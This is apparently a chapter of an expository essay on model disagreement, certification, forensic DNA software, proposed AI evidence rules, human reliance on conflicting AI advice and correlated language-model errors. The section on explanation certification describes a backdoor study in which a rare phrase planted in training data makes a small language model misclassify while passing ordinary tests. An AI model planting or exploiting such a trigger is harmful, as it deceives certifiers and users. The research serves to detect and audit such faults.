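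### What disagreement proves without outcomes

Disagreement between models puts a lower limit on their number of errors, even before anyone knows the correct answers. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and differ on 20. Exactly one model is wrong on each of those 20, so together they made at least 20 errors, and at least one of them made 10 or more. On the other 80 questions, they are either both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

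The two models' average error rate is half the rate at which they disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. In the example, that is 10% plus the unknown rate at which both are wrong. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a general version for any collection of models.

The same reasoning applies to the fertility study, even before any pregnancy test results are known. When five models give conflicting yes-or-no predictions for a patient, at least one must be wrong. The models disagreed about 87 of the 110 patients, so together they made at least 87 errors, and at least one model was wrong for 18 or more patients.

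Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, stresses that disagreement proves two experts are not both perfect, but complete agreement rules out nothing, because both could have every answer wrong. The paper's general method lists all the scores that are logically consistent with the observed answers. If none of these scores satisfies a required standard, at least one expert has failed it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this method to monitor language models that grade other language models' work.

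A certifier could use disagreement between two models as a simple alarm. If it requires 95% accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions, each model may make at most five errors, so two models that meet the standard can disagree on at most ten questions. If they disagree on more than ten, at least one has fallen short. The alarm cannot go off by mistake, provided every question has a right answer, but it does not show which model failed. Corrada-Emmanuel compares such devices to smoke alarms, which cannot identify the cause of a fire or put it out. The alarm also does not go off when both models get the same questions wrong.

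Certifiers often take their answer keys from human experts, who may disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel cites a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies on which the human experts agreed only about 80% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer, two experts who differ on 20% of them must have an average error rate of at least 10%. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes an answer key based on divided experts should report the highest accuracy those experts could have had.

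Other researchers have tried to use disagreement to estimate the error rate itself, not only its lower limit. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, used the rate at which two independently trained models differed on cases without known answers to estimate error and to choose between models. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained the same neural network twice with different random starting points. The two copies' disagreement rate was very close to their error rate, although it could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

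If that held everywhere, a clinic could estimate a model's error rate by training it twice and counting how often the two copies disagree. By the formula above, the disagreement rate equals the error rate only when exactly half of each copy's errors are shared by the other, and nothing guarantees this proportion. On the X-rays that Lockfisch and colleagues studied, nearly all of the 50 copies gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, so a clinic that relied on this method could underestimate the model's error rate without any warning.

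### Catching errors that two models share

Some shared errors can still be detected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a checker can establish this without knowing any arithmetic.

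The number of such cases is a lower limit on the models' shared errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check will find those six. It will miss the other four because at least one model rejected the true claim in each. The check cannot distinguish two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

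Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five datasets. For some datasets and methods of reading the models' answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The share of these errors that the check detected varied widely and was low for models that rarely contradicted themselves. Training a model to be consistent could therefore disable the check without making the model more accurate.

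The method suits language models, which evaluate each claim separately. It would be of little use for a fertility model that gives only a probability of success, because the probability of failure is one minus that number, so the two are always consistent.

### What reconciled models can still get wrong

Reconcile changes predictions only where the models disagree. If A and B both give a group of patients a 70% chance and the true rate is 40%, Reconcile won't correct the error. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a step that examines each model separately. For each new case, the step finds similar past cases and checks whether the model's errors on them were mostly in one direction. Used alone, this step lowered accuracy on all four datasets, perhaps because the researchers compared each case with only five others.

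Another method that has been tried is to treat a recorded outcome as an error when it strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, and to change the record to match the prediction. This may help when clerks have entered data incorrectly. But it is dangerous when the models share a blind spot, because it overwrites the surprising outcomes, which are then the only evidence of the blind spot.

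Models can also come to agree without any procedure. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* proves that several common training methods produce models that agree closely once the models are large enough or combine enough parts, even if two teams train them separately. The proof does not require the models to be accurate. In one example, each team combines models it draws at random from a large supply in which nearly all are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Until a team draws the perfect model, both teams' combinations will be about equally bad and will agree.

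Agreement between models also doesn't establish any one person's chance of the outcome. Roth and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or each day's weather might be fixed in advance, so that its chance is either 0% or 100%. Records of past weather fit both explanations equally well. Similarly, the corrected figure of 0.6 is right for the 200 patients as a group, but the group could consist of 120 women who were almost certain to become pregnant and 80 who had almost no chance. A third model that could tell these two groups apart would be much more accurate than A or B, and the agreement between A and B doesn't rule out such a model.

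A more practical limit is the need for outcomes from the disputed group itself, in patients whose records neither developer used in training. If 120 of 200 such patients became pregnant, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true rate between about 53% and 67%, which is enough to show that B's prediction of 0.3 was badly wrong. If 12 of 20 did, the range would be about 36% to 81%, and raising B's prediction by exactly 0.3 would be mostly guesswork.

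To guarantee near agreement on new patients too, Roth and colleagues need a number of cases that grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.2, that is 200,000 cases, ignoring constants and smaller terms. The guarantee covers the worst case, and Behzad and colleagues succeeded with about a thousand COMPAS records. But the 110 patients in the fertility study are too few by either measure, especially since Reconcile would have to divide them into groups.

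Someone must also be able to change the predictions. If B is a sealed commercial model, a clinic cannot alter it but can still add 0.3 to its output. The correction applies only to patients for whom A's prediction is well above B's, so the clinic has to run both models on everyone, even if it reports only one prediction. If A's developer releases an update, that group of patients changes and B's correction may no longer be valid. A certificate would have to cover the versions of both models and the list of corrections together.

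### Answers that anyone can check

Some disagreements, most clearly those in mathematics, can be settled by checking a proof, without outcome data or a track record. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the accepted axioms and rules. If one model labels a statement false and another produces a proof of it that the program accepts, the second model is right, regardless of how often either has been right before or whether anyone can follow how the second found the proof.

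People can inspect a machine-checked proof even when an opaque model wrote it, so Duede's objection that nobody can inspect a model's reasons loses its force here. Users have to trust the checking program, which is far simpler than the model, and people have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant to ask. If neither model can supply a proof, the checker cannot help decide between them.

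Some disagreements between models can be settled by checking evidence. If two models disagree about whether a large number is prime, one can settle the matter by giving two smaller numbers that multiply to produce it. If they disagree about whether a lump is cancerous, a laboratory can often decide by examining a tissue sample. But there is no similar sample to examine when they disagree about whether a treatment will succeed next month.

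## Letting human judges decide after hearing the reasons

When no proof or tissue sample can settle a disagreement, people can still look at the reasons behind each answer. On this view, a prediction should be given no weight until someone can examine its basis and the people it affects can contest it. Courts already ask this of human experts. An engineer who testifies about a fallen bridge must explain the measurements and assumptions behind the opinion, and the other side can challenge each one. If two models gave a fertility patient conflicting forecasts, her doctor would ask what each was based on and reject any forecast based on a mistake.

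Ross would accept an opaque model's test results in place of its reasons. Supporters of the stricter view reply that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that tests of predictions can miss serious faults.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, whose doubts about black boxes Ross quotes, argues that developers should make models for high-stakes decisions readable from the start. The usual alternative is to build an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. Rudin objects that such an explanation is a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the first model in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

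An interpretable model is its own explanation. One of Rudin's examples predicts rearrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else and is about as accurate as COMPAS. A 40-year-old whose file wrongly lists four offences instead of three can see that the mistake changes the prediction and ask the judge to correct it. If the prediction came from an opaque model, they might never learn that the number of offences mattered.

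Readable models can still disagree, as the eight heart-risk scores did, but a doctor can see why. If one score counts family history and another ignores it, a doctor who knows that the patient's father died young of a heart attack has a reason to prefer the first.

Rudin's case is strongest for well-organised data such as criminal records. It is harder to make for protein shapes, where no rival came close to AlphaFold2. A strict rule against opaque models would have kept biologists from using the best predictions available.

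### Faults that no test of predictions reveals

Even a model with excellent test results may contain a fault that the test cases never trigger. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn this worry into a theorem. Choose any gap β between 0 and 1 and any loss of accuracy γ between 0 and ½. The theorem states that there are two models, f and f′, a test population P and a different population P′ that the models meet in use, for which all of the following hold:

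- On P, the two models get identical results on every measure that a tester can compute from the inputs, the correct answers and the predictions. These measures include accuracy, calibration and coverage, which is how often the set of answers a model offers contains the right one.
- The explanation fidelity of f is 1, while that of f′ is at most 1 − β. Fidelity here means how closely a model's sensitivity to each input matches a reference profile.
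- On P′, f′ is less accurate than f by at least γ.

The proof constructs such a pair. Let v be an input that equals 0 for every case in P. Model f ignores v, while f′ uses the same formula but adds W × v to the score, where W is a large number. During the test, W × v is 0, so the two models give the same predictions. In use, v equals 1 for some cases, and adding W reverses f′'s predictions for them.

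For example, v could be a label that a new scanner prints in the corner of each X-ray. If no test image came from that scanner, a model that treats the label as a sign of disease will score the same on the test as one that ignores it. In a simulation by Shakhovska and colleagues, the two models' test results were identical, but in use the sound model was 82% accurate and the compromised one 41%.

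They also tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they had trained to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a rare phrase in some of the training messages. On ordinary test messages, coverage stayed between 88% and 90%, as it did without the planted phrase. But when they added the phrase to messages the model should have marked as unpopular, it got up to 99% of them wrong, compared with 39% for a model trained without it.

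The theorem shows that such pairs exist but not that they are common. It assumes that the tester sees only cases from P, so it doesn't apply to someone who monitors the model after its release. The requirement that v be exactly 0 throughout the test matters less, because a second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly in the test population and shows that the difference in test results shrinks towards zero as the variation shrinks.

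Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that a certifier who cannot see inside a model cannot rule out this kind of fault before release. They suggest that auditors inspect the model on the seller's premises, or that the seller deposit a copy with a third party. But the proof does not cover testers who can submit invented cases. Such a tester could set v to 1 and watch the prediction change. This kind of testing is practical for a risk score with 20 inputs, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all on a language model.

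The fidelity measure compares a model with a reference profile, so even with access to the model's workings, someone has to know that the reference is sound. A heavy weight on an input that never varied in the tests could be a planted fault or correct knowledge about a rare disease. The theorem is therefore a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's workings, but a weaker one for Rudin's demand that the model be readable.

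### Two DNA programs and one item of evidence

Criminal courts have already had to deal with two programs that analysed the same evidence and gave very different results. Police often collect DNA from objects that several people have touched. The resulting profile is a mixture, which appears as a series of peaks at places on the genome called loci, and many combinations of people could have produced it. Laboratories use probabilistic genotyping programs to interpret these mixtures. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide for American judges, describes how they work:

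1. An analyst enters settings, including an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture.
2. The program simulates many combinations of contributors' genetic types and works out how likely each combination would be to produce the observed profile.
3. It reports a likelihood ratio for the claim that the suspect contributed to the mixture.

These programs are less opaque than a neural network because their developers can state the principles behind them. But nobody can follow by hand the thousands of simulations in a single run, and developers have often claimed the code as a trade secret. The programs also produce a number no matter how poor the sample is.

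In a federal case in California, STRmix and TrueAllele, the two programs that American laboratories use most, analysed DNA from a drug package. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix found the profile 24 times more probable if he had not contributed to the mixture than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population.

Both programs' results pointed towards exclusion, but the gap between them could still change a verdict. Suppose the other evidence made the odds 100 to 1 that the defendant had handled the package and left DNA in the mixture. STRmix's ratio would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, an 81% chance that he had contributed, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would reduce them to 1 to 12,000.

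To find the cause, William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, compared the two programs' results locus by locus in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). Each program combines the evidence from separate loci by multiplying their ratios, so small differences between the programs at each locus can compound into a huge one. With 20 loci, a 1.72-fold difference at each would produce a total difference of about 50,000-fold, roughly the gap between 24 and 1.2 million.

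Thompson traced the gap to several choices. The programs used different thresholds for ignoring small peaks as noise, different estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and different modelling methods. At some loci, TrueAllele had also assigned ratios by an ad hoc procedure. Thompson concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". He called for laboratories to test the programs on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the evidence in a case. He also criticised how reports and testimony present both programs' results.

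TrueAllele's developers gave a simpler explanation. In a published letter that Cybergenetics' *Journal of Forensic Sciences publishes response Letter to Case Report* (2024) summarises, the company's chief scientist and two co-authors attributed the gap to the amount of data. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, because STRmix ignores peaks below a height that the laboratory chooses. They ran STRmix again with different thresholds, in the usual units of peak height:

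| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

At the lowest threshold, STRmix came close to TrueAllele's 1.2 million, which is good evidence that the threshold accounts for most of the gap. The reruns don't support the letter's further claim that more data yields more information, at least not in any simple way. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks but made the evidence about six times weaker. The reruns do support Thompson's main point, because a setting that each laboratory chooses for itself changed the result by a factor of about nine million.

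The reply also doesn't establish which threshold is right. Very small peaks can be real DNA or noise, and two programs that both count noise as data will agree. The Federal Judicial Center notes that a case sample has no known correct ratio to check either program against.

Tests on mixtures from known people give a better idea of how often the programs conflict. Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins, in *A tale of two PG systems*, made 48 mock samples with two to four contributors and compared the programs' results 152 times. In about 91% of comparisons, the programs agreed on whether the evidence supported a person's presence in the mixture, counted against it or was inconclusive. Only two of the 14 disagreements were outright contradictions. In the other 12, one program gave an inconclusive result and the other did not.

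The programs' numbers matched less closely for people who left less than 100 trillionths of a gram of DNA. Greenspoon and colleagues reanalysed seven of the 14 disputed mixtures in STRmix with a threshold of 10, and its results for these contributors moved closer to TrueAllele's. The programs agree on most samples and tend to conflict on the faintest, where a lawyer has the most reason to question the result. *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, a thesis from the University of California, Davis, found no statistically significant differences between them on 36 mixtures of two to five people.

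According to the thesis, STRmix excluded the defendant and TrueAllele was inconclusive in an earlier New York murder case, People v. Hillary (2016). But the court ruled on a STRmix result that the prosecution wanted to use against Hillary. The judge kept it out because the state police laboratory had not validated STRmix for its own work.

Access to a program's code can reveal faults that comparing results would miss. New York City's laboratory wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. According to the Federal Judicial Center, outside auditors found problems in its code that mattered in individual cases, and judges gave defence lawyers and the public access to the code. The city no longer uses the program.

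### How courts handle rival experts

American federal judges don't begin by deciding which of two experts is right. They first decide whether the jury may hear each one. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony has enough facts or data behind it.
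3. The expert used reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert applied them reliably to the case.

Judges often ask whether anyone has tested an expert's method, what its error rate is and whether specialists accept it. Two experts who contradict each other can both satisfy the judge. Each side's lawyer then questions the other side's expert in front of the jury, which decides whom to believe. The jurors are novices in Goldman's sense, but they have help from lawyers whose job is to find the weak points in each expert's argument.

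Judges can also appoint their own expert, though they seldom do, and both sides may question that expert. Australian courts often use joint testimony, in which the rival experts meet before the trial and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. They then testify side by side and may question each other.

Both procedures could be adapted to programs. A judge could appoint an independent laboratory to run STRmix and TrueAllele on known mixtures that resemble the disputed sample. The reruns of STRmix at new thresholds already resemble the experts' meeting, since they showed which assumption caused most of the disagreement. Programs have an advantage here, because a human expert cannot forget one assumption and judge the case again from scratch. This method works less well for two neural networks, which have no short list of settings to compare.

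### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI model, but it doesn't clearly cover a model's output that a lawyer presents without an expert. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition program and tell the jury the result without knowing how the program works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to cover such output. The new rule would apply Rule 702's four tests to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person.

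The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require the side offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice so that it could prepare a challenge.

The committee's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain how a model reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The side offering the result can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the model and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a compromise between Rudin's position and Ortmann's.

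According to the note, judges should also check whether the training data represents the population in the case and whether the system was validated in similar circumstances. They should ask whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and whether the opposing side can get access to it. The committee still worried that nobody can cross-examine a machine, so it suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

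The draft contains no guidance for a court when two AI systems both pass but contradict each other. Presumably the jury would hear both, as it does with human experts.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The standing committee that oversees federal court rules approved an earlier version for public comment in June 2025, but a year later it decided to take no action for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes a letter in which Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor,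 replied that "the status quo already allows this".

The advisory committee planned to consult technology experts in autumn 2026. In mid-October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that judges were still considering changes to the evidence rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

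### How people use conflicting advice

All these procedures assume that people who hear both sides can usually tell which is right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people handle advice from several AI models at once. They recruited 348 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing website and gave each of them one of three tasks:

- predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, from a profile dating from about 1994
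- predict whether a defendant in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years
- predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again

Each participant judged 50 cases. For each case they made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but the trees got different cases wrong. A language model wrote a short explanation for each piece of advice, based on the three facts that most influenced the tree.

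Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. After advice on the income task, those with three advisers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 71% for those with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Having three advisers rather than one made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

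Agreement had a strong effect. The table shows what participants with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Advisers' vote | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 21% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
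| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

When all three advisers agreed, participants accepted more correct advice but also abandoned more of their own correct answers, which Tsuchiya and Baba call overreliance. Some of it was reasonable, since unanimous panels were usually right. Three advisers with independent errors would have been right about 93% of the time when they agreed. But these trees all came from the same 500 training cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence, and participants had little way to judge how much weaker.

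A single dissenter among five advisers made participants more willing to keep their own answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the vote was three to two, advice brought no significant improvement on any task, and participants became less confident on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. A simpler explanation is that participants had little to gain from the advice. They were already right about 64% of the time, and, as with Ross's majorities, a three-to-two vote among independent advisers is no more reliable than a single adviser, who here is right 70% of the time. The lack of improvement is therefore not strong evidence that participants reasoned badly.

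In another test, the researchers gave the advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. One participant found an adviser called William "a bit pushy", but accuracy did not change.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from one AI system, which combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

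This split was within one system, so people might react differently to two separate models. The result for written explanations is more troubling for the idea of judging by reasons. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improved people's accuracy because the advice was usually right, but they did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

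Reasons can also appeal to people in ways unrelated to accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday moral dilemmas and a choice of three AI advisers. Participants most often chose, 40% of the time, the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Hearing a sympathetic argument for the other side may be useful when, as in these dilemmas, there is no correct answer. But a reason that suits a patient's values is not evidence that a medical forecast is right.

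The participants in these experiments were not trained judges, and nobody cross-examined the models for them. In the DNA case, specialists with access to the data found out why the programs disagreed, which a jury would probably have missed. Examining reasons seems to work better when experts have time and can rerun the programs than when a layperson reads two short explanations.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

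People may be more useful if they give their own judgment before they see the model's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among one AI and two people, but it needs the second person only when the first two judges disagree. Let h be each person's accuracy and a the AI's. If their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

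h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases that both people would get right, and the second covers cases that the AI and only one of the people would get right. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the result is 0.826, slightly better than the AI alone. With h = 0.6, it is 0.744, which is worse. People must be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve on an AI that is 80% accurate, and more than about 81% of the time to improve on one that is 95% accurate.

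Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They combined judgments that people had already made without AI advice. In all 10 datasets, the procedure was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. Against advice with explanations, it was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

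The advantage came from people's tendency to reject advice that contradicts them. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same answer as the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did worse than ordinary advice. People who saw wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

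Across both kinds of dispute, these averages imply that the tiebreaker was right about 62% of the time, compared with about 52% for people who saw the advice and decided for themselves. Accepting the AI's answer in every dispute would also have been right about 62% of the time, so on average the second person added little accuracy beyond the AI's, though a person did approve every final answer. This took considerable extra work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

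The same idea could help when two models conflict, although Berger and colleagues did not test that. A fertility doctor could write down a forecast before looking at either model's. If the models then disagree, the doctor's forecast is separate evidence that their fluent explanations have not influenced. It is most useful when the doctor knows something about the patient that neither model used. If the doctor makes the same mistakes as one of the models, the forecast will tend to favour that model for no good reason.

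## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A forecast from a doctor or another model helps settle a conflict between two models only if it is wrong about different patients than they are. If five models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right in about 84% of cases. If the five always err together, the majority will be right in only 70%, so four of the models add nothing. The value of pooling and of Ross's convergence test therefore depends on how much real models' errors overlap. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same public test questions.

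### When a second opinion adds evidence

In Goldman's argument about counting experts, the weight of a second expert's agreement depends on how much more likely the second is to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. For independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, agreement is four times as likely when the first is right, so it multiplies the odds that the first is right by 4. A disciple who agrees with whatever his guru says is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

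Real models usually fall in between. For example, a second model might agree with the first in 90% of the cases where the first is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. The second model would still be right 80% of the time overall, but its agreement would multiply the odds that the answer is right by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, agreement between the two models would give odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86% confidence, compared with 80% for one model alone and 94% for two independent models.

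Two sources can depend on each other in this way without either copying the other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, while the millions judge it male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, the millions count as one opinion, even if they have never met, and the chicken is equally likely to be male or female. According to Barnett, this is because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree. Models that different companies train separately on much the same text may agree for the same reason.

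*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that a student may check that a classmate is reliable before copying their answer, in which case the copied answer seems to provide some evidence. Barnett replies that the evidence comes from the check. We would have learned just as much if the student had checked the classmate's reliability and then missed the exam. A model trained on another model's answers does not make such a check, though its developers may have had good reasons for choosing that model to imitate.

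Barnett also defines full independence in a way testers can use. Two opinions are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning one does not change the probability of the other. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of independence. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right, so researchers have to look at the errors.

### How many models a panel is worth

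The usual summary is r, the average correlation between the errors of each pair of models. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. If the errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single error. A group of k models is therefore worth as much as

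k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones, which is its effective number of models. The two models in the 86% example have r = 0.5, so they are worth 2/1.5, or about 1.3. However many models a user adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With the models' average error rate of about 32%, this correlation means that a model was wrong about 59% of the time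 when another model was wrong, compared with about 20% of the time when the other was right.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. For independent models with the same accuracy, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

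Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI uses the same kind of question as the main test, MNLI. In AlphaNLI, models choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Effective number of the nine | Best single model | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
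| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference to the effective number on MNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best model from each developer did not raise it either, since the remaining seven models had an effective number of 1.93. The two most strongly correlated models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

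People did better on the first three tests, where Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours the humans because their most common answer was used as the answer key, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

### Which models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of the question. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). For every pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 12.7%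 by chance.

This measure differs from Kohli's, which asks only whether two models miss the same questions. Both matter to a majority vote. Models that miss the same question but scatter across different wrong options leave no false majority, while models that choose the same one do. In the Colombian law test, on which a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

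Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models most often chose the same wrong option. On HuggingFace, two models from the same developer did so about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and sharing a base design added about 8 points. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option as other models about 5 points more often, and the rate was higher still when both models were accurate. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore bring less variety than it seems to.

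Models from different companies can also be near-copies of each other. One Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions on a test, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for Gemini and each of the other two. The mean was 0.77, so by the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some questions may have been settled before the models' training ended,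 so Spiro also excluded the 27% on which all three models were extremely confident and right. The mean correlation on the rest was 0.78.

These figures overstate how far the models share mistakes, because forecast errors include luck. If two forecasters both give a 60% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, each is 0.4 too low when an event happens and 0.6 too high when it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that luck doesn't fully explain the models' higher correlations, but the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

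### Fewer errors or less similar ones

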